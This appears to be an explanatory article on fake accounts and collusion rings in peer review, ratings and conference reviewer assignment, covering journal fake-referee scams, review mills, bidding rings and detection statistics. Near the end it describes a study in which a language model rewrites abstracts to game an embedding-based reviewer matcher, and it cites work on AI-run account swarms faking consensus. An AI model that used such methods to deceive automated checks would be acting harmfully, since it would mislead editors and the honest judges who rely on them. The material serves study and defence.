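# Fake and colluding accounts in automated review and ranking systems

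## How many separate judgements become one score

Review and ranking systems combine many people's judgements into a single score or an ordered list. Conferences choose papers based on the scores of a few referees, shops display their customers' average star rating, and citation indexes rank researchers by how often other papers cite theirs. People rely on such scores because any one judge may be careless, ignorant or biased, whereas the mistakes of many judges tend to cancel out. This only works if there really are many judges. When one person secretly runs several accounts, or several account holders privately agree on what to say, their judgements amount to a single judgement, but most systems count each one separately.

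Scoring systems take different kinds of input. Referees for the competition track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, give each proposal a number from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Shoppers give products one to five stars. On some leaderboards for AI models, visitors compare two answers and vote for the better one, and the site converts thousands of these votes into a rating for each model. A citation index adds one to a paper's count when another paper cites it, and charts of music or apps count plays and downloads. The score is not always a plain average. Amazon, for example, takes account of how recent a review is and whether the reviewer bought the product. Under nearly all of these rules, each account counts as a separate judge, so another account with the same verdict counts as more evidence for it.

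In 1907 Francis Galton took the guesses from an ox-weighing contest at a country fair and found that their average was close to the animal's true weight. According to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, errors cancel in this way when the guesses are independent and scatter evenly around the right answer. The Marquis de Condorcet had reached a stronger result for yes-or-no questions in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out in modern form. If voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the probability of a correct majority grows with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If 101 such voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

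A dishonest group breaks both conditions at once, since its members' judgements move together and all lean the same way.

### One person with many accounts, and many people with one plan

The best-known name for this problem, the "Sybil attack", comes from computer science research on peer-to-peer systems. These systems keep copies of a file on several remote computers so that one faulty computer cannot destroy it, but the extra copies protect nothing if those computers are really one machine under several names. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur therefore distinguished an entity (the actual machine or person) from an identity (the name it presents), and used the term for an attack in which one entity forges many identities. Douceur also argued that such forgery is practically impossible to rule out without a central authority to vouch for identities. A *Sybil account* is thus one of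 several accounts that the same person or group secretly controls.

A *collusion ring* is a group of real people, or their accounts, who secretly agree to favour each other's work. In a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM, Michael Littman described a ring at an artificial intelligence conference that he did not name. The conference hid authors' names from reviewers, so the colluders told each other their papers' titles in order to recognise them. They concealed their connections, bid on each other's papers (that is, said they would like to review them), and wrote glowing reviews of the ones they were assigned. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) models a ring as a cycle in which each reviewer judges a paper by the next reviewer and the last judges a paper by the first, so everyone gains without any two of them needing to swap reviews.

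Fake accounts and collusion require different remedies. A perfect identity check would stop Sybil accounts but not a ring of genuine professors, since each of them is who they say they are. In practice the two problems overlap, and some of the colluders in Littman's account bid from duplicate accounts as well as their own.

A *shilling attack*, or profile injection, adds fake user profiles to a recommender system, which is software that suggests films or products based on other users' ratings. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, distinguished "push" attacks, which get an item recommended to more people, from "nuke" attacks, which do the opposite. *Manufactured consensus* is the appearance of wide, independent agreement created by accounts or documents under common control. Park (2026), reviewing Samuel Woolley's book *Manufacturing Consensus*, describes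 the aim as an illusion of popularity that leads real people to join in. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of AI-controlled accounts to fake agreement far more convincingly than earlier bots, which mostly repeated the same message.

### Two small calculations

Suppose a product has 20 honest ratings that average 3.0 stars, for a sum of 60. Five fake 5-star ratings bring the sum to 85 and the number of ratings to 25, so the average rises to 3.4.

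Suppose a paper has four referees, each of whom would honestly give it 5 on a ten-point scale, for an average of 5.0. If one of them is an ally of the author and gives it 10 instead, the sum is 25 and the average is 6.25.

In both cases, the shift in a plain average equals the attacker's share of the judgements multiplied by the distance between the false score and the honest average. For the product this is one fifth of 2 stars, or 0.4, and for the paper one quarter of 5 points, or 1.25. Because the shift depends on the attacker's share, the two settings invite different attacks. A shop accepts any number of ratings, so the attacker adds accounts, and needs more of them when there are more honest customers. The same 0.4 shift on a product with 2,000 honest ratings would take 500 fakes. For this reason, Lam and Riedl expected items with few ratings to be the easiest to move. A paper has a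 small, fixed panel, so an ally who takes an honest referee's place gives the attacker a large share of the judgements without any need for many accounts.

Rounding can increase the effect of fake ratings. On a site that shows averages to the nearest half star, the product above needs only 3.25 to appear as 3.5, and three fake ratings are enough to reach that. Fake ratings also add to the total number of ratings, which makes the score look better supported than it is. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (Michael Luca, 2011) found that the number of reviews behind a restaurant's average on the review site Yelp affects how strongly customers respond to it.

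Both calculations are simplifications, because conference referees discuss a paper before making recommendations, and the chairs who decide can discount a review that looks odd. An average shows how much an ally can shift a paper's score, but not how likely the paper is to be accepted.

### What correlation takes away

Judgements can overlap without anyone lying, and statisticians have a standard way of measuring the loss. Suppose each of n judges makes an error with variance σ² (variance measures how widely the errors scatter) and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. If the judges were independent, their average would have variance σ²/n. With correlation it has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because averaging cannot remove the part of the error that the judges share. One can then ask how many independent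 judges would give an average of the same precision. The answer is the effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 judges and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of judges is 100/10.9, or about 9, even though a correlation that slight would be hard to notice between any two judges. Adding judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

| Judges | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 |
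|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, remarked on how low these ceilings tend to be. Recent measurements come from panels of language models, whose errors researchers can compare over large sets of questions with reference answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula, which Kohli takes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed,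 they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten, which made it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. These figures are specific to the models and tasks tested and can't be assumed to hold for human referees.

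Human judges can make the same mistakes without colluding. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not make their votes statistically independent. They may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. This makes fraud harder to detect by looking for agreement, because referees from one school of thought may agree for years without ever discussing it.

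Averaging can still be useful when judgements are dependent. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) compared the expected squared error of a crowd's combined estimate with that of one member drawn from the crowd. The combined estimate nearly always had the lower expected error, even when members were biased. The best crowds had members whose errors were negatively correlated, so one judge's overestimate tended to offset another's underestimate. Kohli's results look less favourable, since the best single model roughly equalled or beat the panel in every test, but Kohli could use the reference answers to identify that model. Davis-Stober and colleagues make an exception for cases where one can identify the best judge with certainty, which a review system can seldom do.

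The formula also shows that duplicate accounts can make a score less precise even when their owner is sincere. Suppose one customer posts the same honest opinion from five accounts, alongside 20 independent customers. Of the 300 pairs among the 25 accounts, 10 agree perfectly and the rest are unrelated, so the average correlation is one thirtieth and the effective number is about 14. The 20 customers alone would have given a more precise score.

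The effective number measures lost precision, but an attacker does something worse by pushing the average in one direction. Somebody who always gives 5 stars, for example, adds no scatter. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority is right. The shift in the average is the better guide to the damage done by a deliberate attack.

### The attacker's calculation

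Whether an attack is worth making depends on a handful of quantities. Let m be the number of accounts it needs and c the cost of each. Let V be the value of the higher rank, q the chance of discovery, and L the penalty that follows discovery. If discovery also wipes out the gain, the attack pays when

(1 − q)V > cm + qL

The sections that follow take up these quantities one system at a time. Some rough magnitudes are already available.

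Fake accounts can be very cheap. Many platforms confirm a new account by sending a code to a telephone number, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) reports the average grey-market price of a confirmation over the year to July 2025. It was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and identity rules are stricter. The services that sell these confirmations are not always reliable. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A confirmed account also needs more work before it can pass as a convincing reviewer. According to Lam and Riedl, an attacker has to supply ratings for each profile, get past the tests that sites use to keep out automated visitors, and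 learn how the system works.

A better rank can be worth far more than the fake accounts used to gain it. Luca estimated that one extra star on Yelp raises an independent restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%, but found no effect for chains. For an independent restaurant with sales of $500,000 a year, that is $25,000 to $45,000. Raising the average of 20 honest ratings from 3.0 to 4.0 takes 20 fake five-star ratings. Suppose that each costs $5, including the written review, for a total of $100, and that only a tenth of the lower revenue figure, $2,500, is profit. If the only penalty were losing the fake reviews, the attack would pay unless the chance of discovery exceeded 96%. This example applies invented costs to a real estimate, but it suggests that the price of accounts alone is a weak deterrent. *Attacking Recommender Systems* (Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre, 2007) reached a similar conclusion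 using a cost-benefit model in which attackers made a profit even after paying for every rating they inserted.

In peer review, an attacker may need only one ally, whom they reward with favours rather than money. The potential gain is large. Littman reports that the big computing conferences, each held once a year, accept 15 to 25% of submissions, and that some countries tie promotion and salary to the number of papers accepted. Chance already plays a great part in the outcome. When NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same tenth of its submissions in 2014, one committee rejected almost 60% of the papers that the other had accepted. A friendly referee may well determine whether a paper of middling quality is accepted.

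Researchers, however, risk their reputations, while the owner of a throwaway account does not. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that deceptive bidding can lead to an ethics investigation and exclusion from future committees. Its *Main Track Handbook* (2026) adds that papers may be rejected without review over false declarations of conflicts of interest. Such penalties deter people only to the extent that they are likely to be caught, and Littman doubted that organisers had the investigative tools to hold colluders to account. Schroeder and colleagues, writing about social media, do not expect any technical defence to stop every attack. They would judge a defence by how much it raises the attacker's costs and the likelihood of exposure.

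## Fake reviewers and review rings in journals

Academic journals usually send a paper to two or three referees, and some authors supplied all of them. They could do this because many journals invite authors to suggest reviewers, which helps busy editors find experts in narrow fields. The biochemist Jennifer Nyborg said in 2014 that most of the journals she submitted to asked for at least five names.

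Ferguson, Marcus and Oransky described how authors abused the custom of suggesting their own referees in "The peer-review scam", a 2014 article for Nature that also appeared in Scientific American as *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*. The suggested referee may be a real scientist or an invented one, but the email address supplied goes to the author or a friend. If the editor accepts the suggestion, the journal's software sends login details to that address, and whoever reads them can sign in under the referee's name without further proof of identity. The editor then receives a favourable report that appears to come from an independent expert.

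Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher in South Korea, used faked email addresses to review his own papers at several Informa Healthcare journals. The reviews looked ordinary, mostly favourable with a few suggestions for improvement, but they often came back within 24 hours. In 2012 Claudiu Supuran, who edited one of the journals, confronted Moon, who readily admitted writing many of them. Informa's journals retracted 28 papers. The total later rose to 35, according to *Retraction count grows to 35 for scientist who faked emails* by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn research. Moon accepted the blame but added that editors are supposed to check whether a suggested referee works at the author's institution or has written papers with the author.

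A larger case began in May 2013 with a tip from an author at the Journal of Vibration and Control. Two people claiming to be referees had emailed the author from Gmail accounts, although referees do not normally contact authors directly. The publisher, Sage, wrote to the scientists whose names they had given. One replied that he had not sent the email and did not work in the field. Over the next 14 months, about 20 Sage employees traced the papers written or reviewed under these accounts. They compared the wording of reports, the details of suggested referees, the reference lists and the time each report had taken, which was sometimes only a few minutes. They found 130 suspicious accounts and 60 articles with evidence of rigged review, a ring of authors citing one another, or both.

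Peter Chen, an engineer in Taiwan, co-authored nearly all these articles and later took sole responsibility, according to Taiwan's state news agency. Sage announced the retractions in July 2014. Physics Today's *Peer-review fraud cited in retraction of 60 academic papers* (2014) reported that Chen had reviewed his own work at least once. For most of the 60 articles, the editors had used only referees whom the authors had nominated. Where those referees were all fake, the attacker supplied every review.

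Editors could have caught some fake reviewers by checking their email addresses, but a free email account is weak evidence of fraud because many genuine researchers use one. Robert Lindsay, an editor of Osteoporosis International, often used authors' suggestions to decide whom not to invite. One author had suggested a referee whose first name matched her own and whose surname was her maiden name.

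### Companies that sell a favourable review

Moon and Chen arranged their own reviews, but by the end of 2014 publishers were finding signs that companies arranged reviews for paying customers. That November, BioMed Central, an open-access publisher owned by Springer, discovered fabricated referees at several of its journals. Its *Inappropriate manipulation of peer review* (2015) reported that 43 published articles had been accepted on the basis of such reviews. The publisher suspected agencies that help researchers with English and with submission. Authors gave it the names of agencies that also guaranteed a favourable review for a fee, but it could not tell whether the researchers whose papers were affected knew what had been done on their behalf. BioMed Central removed the box for suggested referees from its submission form.

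Editorial checks at Springer's own journals then found fake email addresses. The publisher's statement, *Retraction of articles from Springer journals* (2015), announced the withdrawal of 64 articles from 10 journals that August. Retraction Watch's *64 more papers retracted for fake reviews, this time from Springer journals* (2015) reported that faked reviews had by then led to more than 230 retractions, about 15% of all retractions since 2012.

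Cohen, Pattanaik and colleagues (2016), in *Organised crime against the academic peer review system*, traced one of these transactions from start to finish. The British Journal of Clinical Pharmacology had published a paper that pooled earlier studies of two heart-failure drugs. None of its authors had published before, and they suggested two eminent American cardiologists as referees. The journal's policy was to use at most one suggested referee, but the editor was impressed by the names and invited both. Both accepted a day later and sent their reports after two and four days. The reports were enthusiastic but had almost no substance, and their English would have been surprising from a professor at a leading American university. One praised the paper at length and asked only for a change in how a statistic was written.

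The fraud emerged when Pattanaik used the paper to teach trainee pharmacologists. A table and a chart did not match because the authors had plotted the number of survivors instead of the number of deaths. One of the cardiologists denied knowing about the report, and the editors could not trace the other. The authors then said that they had paid a company 3,000 yuan, a little under $500, to submit the paper. On the company's website, the editors found "experts" with fabricated addresses and photographs, including a photograph of Henry Kissinger used for a supposed Brazilian woman.

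The editors decided to send future invitations only to institutional email addresses. This makes it harder to invent a referee, but still possible. Retraction Watch has since reported on 94 fake reviewer profiles at AI conferences, 92 of which had working addresses at reputable universities.

In April 2017 Springer withdrew 107 papers from the cancer journal Tumor Biology, all by authors at Chinese institutions. The authors had supplied made-up contact details for their referees, and the researchers Springer reached confirmed that they had not written the reports, according to Caixin's *Retraction of Cancer Papers Highlights Corruption in Chinese Academia* (2017). China's science ministry promised an investigation. Quartz's *It's surprisingly easy to game scientific publishing's most important method* noted that Chinese scientists often rely on outside companies to translate and submit their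 work, so here too some of the authors may not have known about the false details. The method was still in use in 2026, when *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Authors* described suggesting referees with fictitious addresses as one way paper mills get their papers published. Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce poor or fabricated papers and sell places in the list of authors.

### Editors who take part

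A paper mill that successfully bribes a journal's editor does not need fake referees, because the editor chooses the referees and decides whether to accept the paper. *Fake publications in biomedical science* reports at least 12 cases in which paper mills bribed editors or tried to. Ten of the 12 came from a publisher that asked to remain anonymous. The mills offered a payment for each paper and sometimes a batch of citations to the editor's journal.

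Peer review can also be manipulated through guest editors, outside researchers whom many journals allow to run special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme. Special issues were prominent in the collapse of Hindawi, an open-access publisher that retracted around 10,000 papers between 2022 and 2024, most of them in 2023. Ernst (2026), in *When peer review took a holiday*, writes that hundreds of these came from one journal of alternative medicine, and that investigators had found widespread manipulation of the publication process. The Hindawi total covers more than faked reviews, so it cannot be compared directly with the 60 papers in the Chen case or the 107 from Tumor Biology.

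Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, used statistics to look for compromised editors. They began with PLOS ONE, which names the editor who handled each article. 18,329 editors had accepted the journal's 276,956 articles, 702 of which were later retracted. For each editor, the researchers calculated the probability that so many accepted papers would be retracted by chance, given each year's retraction rate. They corrected for the number of editors tested, since a few in a group that large will have unusually many retractions by chance. They then ran the same test on papers that had drawn comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems in published research, and looked for authors whose papers went to the flagged editors unusually often.

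The tests picked out 45 editors. They made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and had handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. PLOS ONE went on to retract about 6% of the papers these editors accepted, compared with less than 0.2% of those accepted by other editors. Some of that gap arises because the test selects editors for their retractions. The pattern of who handled whose papers is better evidence of cooperation. One group of flagged editors, who served between 2020 and 2023 and worked in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted, with nearly identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review. A publisher that suspects a network may examine all of its papers together, which would raise the retraction count for that network but not for unsuspected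 ones.

Speed was a weaker clue here than in Moon's case. The same method flagged 88 editors for accepting unusually many papers within 30 days of submission, but only seven authors whose papers went to those editors more often than chance would explain. A member of the research team who had been an editor at PLOS ONE recalled that the journal at first encouraged quick decisions. Richardson and colleagues flagged 53 editors at ten Hindawi journals for retractions, six of them at more than one journal.

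Brokers connect the paper mills to journals like these. Richardson and colleagues used archived copies of one company's website to track the journals in which it promised publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a large index of research journals, covered 39 of the journals on the 2020 list and later dropped 13 of them (33%), compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. In May 2021 the company removed a group of journals that Scopus had dropped and then added new ones. Removal from an index therefore hurts the journal much more than the broker, who can move to another journal.

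### Review mills

A *review mill* mainly benefits the referees, rather than the author as in the cases so far. The referees write near-identical reports and ask authors to cite the referees' own papers. Chemistry World described an early example, in which María de los Ángeles Oviedo-García found 85 very similar reports, with similar typing errors, in 23 MDPI journals between August 2022 and October 2023.

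*Gaming the peer review system* (Oviedo-García, Aquarius and Bishop, 2026) describes a second review mill, in gynaecological cancer research. The researchers started from one report full of stock phrases and searched the internet for others that used them, finding 195 reports on 170 articles. In 186 of these reports, the reviewer suggested citing papers by members of the network, and authors complied in 142 articles. Five members also had editorial roles. As a check, the researchers read 59 reports by other referees on the same articles. Both the stock phrases and the citation requests were rare in these, so the subject matter alone does not explain the resemblance.

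Authors who receive such a report may have done nothing wrong, but Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee (2025), warned that a journal may still attach a public notice of concern to their article and ask for revisions. The same person may also act as both editor and referee. Richardson (2025) pointed to a PLOS ONE article whose anonymous referee used the same language as the handling editor's signed reviews elsewhere, and opened by thanking the editor for the invitation. The shared wording suggests that this may have happened here, but it is an allegation and not a finding by the journal.

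Publishers can search for repeated wording on a large scale, since they hold the unpublished reports too. Day (2022), in *Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud*, compared 218,204 referee comments from 62,794 accounts at 19 Sage journals. One of the six searches measured the overlap between two comments as

J = (distinct sentences that appear in both) / (distinct sentences in the two together)

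so that 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical sentences. Pairs above 0.5 were very rare. Another search looked for sentences with the same language mistake, which two strangers are unlikely to make independently. Most of the 357 accounts with some duplication formed pairs or small groups, often for innocent reasons. But 47 of them formed one large cluster, which Day took to be fake accounts run by a paper mill. Editors had already rejected some of the manuscripts involved because they suspected a mill. The cluster had reviewed 77 articles, about one in 870. Once a publisher has identified one fake referee, it can also look up every author who recommended that account, so a single discovery may expose many papers.

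Labbé, Hubert and colleagues made a similar comparison of 148,159 reports, mostly from MDPI, in *Evidence of Use of Template-Based Peer Review Reports*. Depending on the collection, 0.5% to 1.3% were highly similar to another report. These figures set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of dishonest reports, because honest referees reuse their own templates and a dishonest one can write a fresh report each time.

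Neither figure can therefore be used to estimate fraud. Language models make it even easier to write reviews in new words. In *Emerging plagiarism in peer-review evaluation reports*, Piniewski, Jarić and colleagues (2024) warned that chatbots could be misused in this way, after finding copied reviews of 50 articles in 19 journals.

The number of reviews a person writes is another possible signal. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* found 741 researchers who each recorded more than 250 reviews between 2020 and 2022, or more than one every five days. Of these, 51% had written a paper with someone whose unusual pattern of co-authors suggested bought authorship. This link is indirect and does not show that any particular review was dishonest. The records also count some reviews twice.

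### Why retractions do not measure how common the fraud is

Retractions for faked reviews rose from more than 110 in late 2014 to more than 230 by August 2015, and to about 450 for the years 2012 to 2016. The count also rises when publishers look harder, so the increase does not by itself show that the fraud was spreading quickly. Springer investigated Tumor Biology in 2015 and retracted papers from it in 2016, but it found the 107 papers retracted in 2017 only after a deeper manual check, according to its statement in Retraction Watch's *A new record* (2017). All 107 dated from 2016 or earlier, so the jump in 2017 reflected when Springer searched. The same inquiry led Springer to 12 more papers in Molecular Neurobiology, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer purge fake reviews takes 10 neuroscience papers* (2017).

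Retraction counts miss failed attempts at fake review. BioMed Central initially knew of only a handful of affected articles and raised the count to 43 by searching all its journals. It also found fabricated referees on a much larger number of manuscripts that its editors had rejected. Review mills are hard to count because most journals keep referees' reports private, so outsiders can compare only the minority that are public.

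Journals often fail to retract papers with documented problems. Richardson and colleagues assembled 2,213 articles that PubPeer users had linked to one another through duplicated images, which implies that the studies did not take place as described. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of them. Retractions can also be too broad. In the Chen case, Sage refused to reinstate papers even for authors who might have known nothing of the ring.

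In November 2025, Sage retracted 45 papers from Clinical Hemorheology and Microcirculation over concerns about peer review, authorship and the research itself. According to Retraction Watch's *Sage journal retracts more than 40 papers* (2026), Sage found the peer review problems through an inquiry that began with the journal's citations. It opened that inquiry after the journal lost its impact factor, a widely used measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

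Estimates that do not rely on retractions vary widely. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites a range of 2% to 46% for the share of manuscripts submitted to journals between 2019 and 2021 that came from paper mills. Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for all publications. They acknowledge that changes in detection effort could produce a false trend, and that organised fraud may always have been widespread and only recently come to light.

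## How colluding reviewers get assigned each other's papers

At a journal, an editor chooses the referees for each paper. The largest AI conferences receive too many papers for that, so they use software to match all the papers with reviewers at once. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software had to distribute 22,495 papers among 24,854 reviewers for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). An author who wants a friendly referee there has to influence the software instead of an editor.

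### From sign-up to assignment

Many of these conferences run on OpenReview, a nonprofit platform where researchers keep profiles listing their employers, email addresses and publications. Organisers recruit reviewers by invitation, through open online forms and from among the authors. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, each submission had to include a nominated reviewer, and anyone with four or more submissions had to help with reviewing or organising. ICML asked reviewers to have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers, and aimed to give each of them five or six submissions. Many reviewers therefore have their own papers under review at the same conference and could trade favourable reviews.

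Reviewers look through the titles and abstracts and bid on the papers they want to review. Software also compares each submission with each reviewer's past papers to produce an affinity score. Organisers collect bids as well because affinity scores are imperfect and people tend to write better reviews of papers they asked for.

The conference then combines the two into a match score. AAAI's 2026 formula was

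S = a^b

where a is the affinity score, between 0 and 1, and the exponent b depends on the bid. An exponent below 1 raises the score, and an exponent of 20 reduces it to almost nothing.

| Bid | b | S if a = 0.3 | S if a = 0.5 | S if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Willing | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| In a pinch | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| No bid | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
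| Not willing | 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An eager reviewer with an affinity of only 0.3 thus comes out ahead of one with an affinity of 0.7 who did not bid.

Finally, an optimiser looks for the set of assignments with the highest total match score. AAAI used this method in 2025, and Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, give a general version that includes conflicts of interest:

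maximise Σ S(p,r) · x(p,r), summed over all papers p and reviewers r

subject to

- Σ x(p,r) over all reviewers = k, for every paper p
- Σ x(p,r) over all papers ≤ L(r), for every reviewer r
- x(p,r) = 0 for every pair (p,r) in C
- x(p,r) is either 0 or 1

Here S(p,r) is the match score between paper p and reviewer r, and x(p,r) is 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 if not. Each paper needs k reviews, and L(r) is the most papers reviewer r can take. C is the set of pairs with a conflict of interest. Under NeurIPS rules, reviewers have a conflict with their relatives, their doctoral supervisors and students, and anyone who has shared an employer or co-written research with them in the past three years.

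The optimiser maximises the total match score, so a paper does not always go to its best-matched reviewer. Suppose two reviewers can take one paper each. Reviewer 1 scores 0.9 on paper A and 0.7 on paper B, while reviewer 2 scores 0.8 and 0.2. Giving each paper to its best available reviewer, starting with A, yields 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The optimiser gives A to reviewer 2 and B to reviewer 1, which yields 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. A colluder can therefore improve the odds of an assignment by raising a match score, but cannot guarantee it. The odds can still be good. Of the 16,010 AAAI reviewers who made at least one positive bid in 2026, more than half received only papers they had bid on, even though AAAI had adopted a new algorithm designed to resist manipulation.

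### False identities

Colluders can influence the assignment by joining the pool of reviewers under someone else's name. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes the 94 fake profiles mentioned earlier, which OpenReview's staff found while investigating several AI conferences between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025. Some belonged to supposed meta-reviewers, the senior referees who weigh the other reviews.

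The impostor signs up with a real scientist's affiliation and publications, but with an email address that the impostor controls. The profile passes the organisers' check of reviewer qualifications because the publications are a real expert's. The impostor then tries to be assigned the paper they submitted under their real name, either by bidding on it or by adjusting the text used to compute the affinity score, and reviews it favourably if assigned. Conflict checks help little because they compare the author with the scientist being impersonated. The scheme resembles authors suggesting fake referees to journals, except that a conference author cannot nominate a referee for a particular paper and has to compete for the assignment. Some impostors created several profiles to improve their chances, and some worked with a partner.

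Each profile had an email address confirmed through a link, and all but two of these addresses were at reputable universities. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, and impostors had exploited this in many of the cases. According to the NeurIPS 2026 handbook, OpenReview automatically activates new profiles that have an institutional address, while other new profiles go through moderation, which can take up to two weeks.

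An impostor who escapes notice may also be invited again, because many conferences import the previous year's list of reviewers. The 94 profiles are only those the staff caught, and Shah and colleagues do not estimate how many remain. They recommend checking that reviewers wrote the publications on their profiles. A later section covers this and other identity checks.

### Coordinated bids

Reviewers who use their own names can improve their chances of being assigned each other's papers by bidding on them. Bidding takes little effort, and the conference cannot tell whether the interest is genuine. Many papers attract very few positive bids, as Xing and Brian point out, so one eager bid can greatly affect the assignment.

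*Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) reports that collusion rings in computer science first came to light in computer architecture. In November 2020, T. N. Vijaykumar published a warning about potential organised fraud in the reviews then under way for ASPLOS, a conference in that field. Littman's 2021 article on a collusion ring in AI also referred to computer architecture, where a junior researcher may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible collusion ring. Littman hoped publicity would help people get out of rings that senior colleagues had drawn them into.

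Besides bidding and writing favourable reviews, the colluders in Littman's account occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. They may also have privately lobbied area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers. Some temporarily changed their names on the conference system while the referees discussed a paper, perhaps to avoid a reputation for defending weak work. The program chairs who ran the conference had uncovered all this, but nobody had published the details, so outsiders cannot check the account or tell how many papers the ring got accepted.

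If AAAI had kept its 2025 algorithm for the 2026 conference, the first round of assignments would have included 950 cases in which two reviewers bid on each other's papers and received them. The new algorithm penalised such pairs and produced none. These reviewers were not necessarily colluding, since two specialists in a narrow field have good reason to want to read each other's work.

Other organisers have abolished bidding. Hsieh and colleagues name CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for language processing conferences. Both now rely more on affinity scores.

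### Strangers who advertise for partners

Xing and Brian found reviewers advertising for collusion partners among strangers in WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels and on X. In their posts, the reviewers name a conference and usually a subject area, and offer to bid on a stranger's submission if the stranger bids on theirs. Each promises to give the other's paper a high score if assigned to review it. Earlier research on collusion had mostly assumed that the members of a ring were colleagues who trusted one another.

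Xing and Brian reproduce three of these conversations, which they translated and paraphrased to make them hard to trace. Some people who replied gave their own subject area, which matters because a partner in a distant field would be an implausible reviewer. Others worried that somebody might report them. The strangers have never worked together, so they have no conflict of interest under the usual rules, and the software doesn't block them from reviewing each other's papers.

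According to Xing and Brian, the posts are public and easy to find, and they recur with each round of submissions. They show that people make and answer these offers, but outsiders cannot see how many go on to bid, get the intended paper and keep their promise, because those steps take place inside the conference system.

AAAI (2026) told its members in August that it had evidence of discussions outside the conference platform that might be attempts to arrange mutual bids. For its 2027 conference, it decided to forbid the matching software from assigning two people to review each other's papers in the main rounds if both had bid to do so. The software can still pair people who did not bid on each other's papers, but it applies a heavy penalty to those matches. The organisers said they would check the reviews from any remaining reciprocal pairs, including those created when a late replacement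 reviewer joined, for unusual or unsupported scores. A ban on pairs does not stop three people from reviewing in a circle, which the next section examines.

### Manipulating the affinity score

Organisers who distrust bids have generally regarded affinity scores as safe. Hsieh and colleagues, whose study appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, tested that assumption on SPECTER, a neural network that many AI conferences use to compare papers. It converts a paper's title and abstract into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, so that papers which cite one another tend to have similar vectors. The similarity between a submission p and a past paper q is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

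sim(p,q) = (v_p · v_q) / (‖v_p‖ ‖v_q‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator divides by their lengths, so only their directions count.

The conference compares a submission with each of a reviewer's past papers, by default the ten most recent, and takes either the mean or the maximum of the similarities. Suppose nine of the papers each have a similarity of 0.6 to the submission and the tenth has 0.9. The mean is 0.63 and the maximum is 0.9. But many conferences let reviewers choose which papers to keep on their profile, so that it reflects their current interests. A reviewer who keeps only the tenth paper scores 0.9 under either rule.

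In the simulated attack, the reviewer kept only the past paper closest to the submission, and the submission's abstract was edited, by a language model in the main experiments, to resemble that paper more closely. The researchers used 3,218 accepted papers from NeurIPS 2023 and 7,900 of its reviewers, and selected pairs in which the reviewer originally ranked 20th, 101st, 501st or 1001st by similarity to the paper. Since OpenReview sets the score of anyone below 100th place to zero, reviewers in the last three groups would have had almost no chance of getting the paper honestly.

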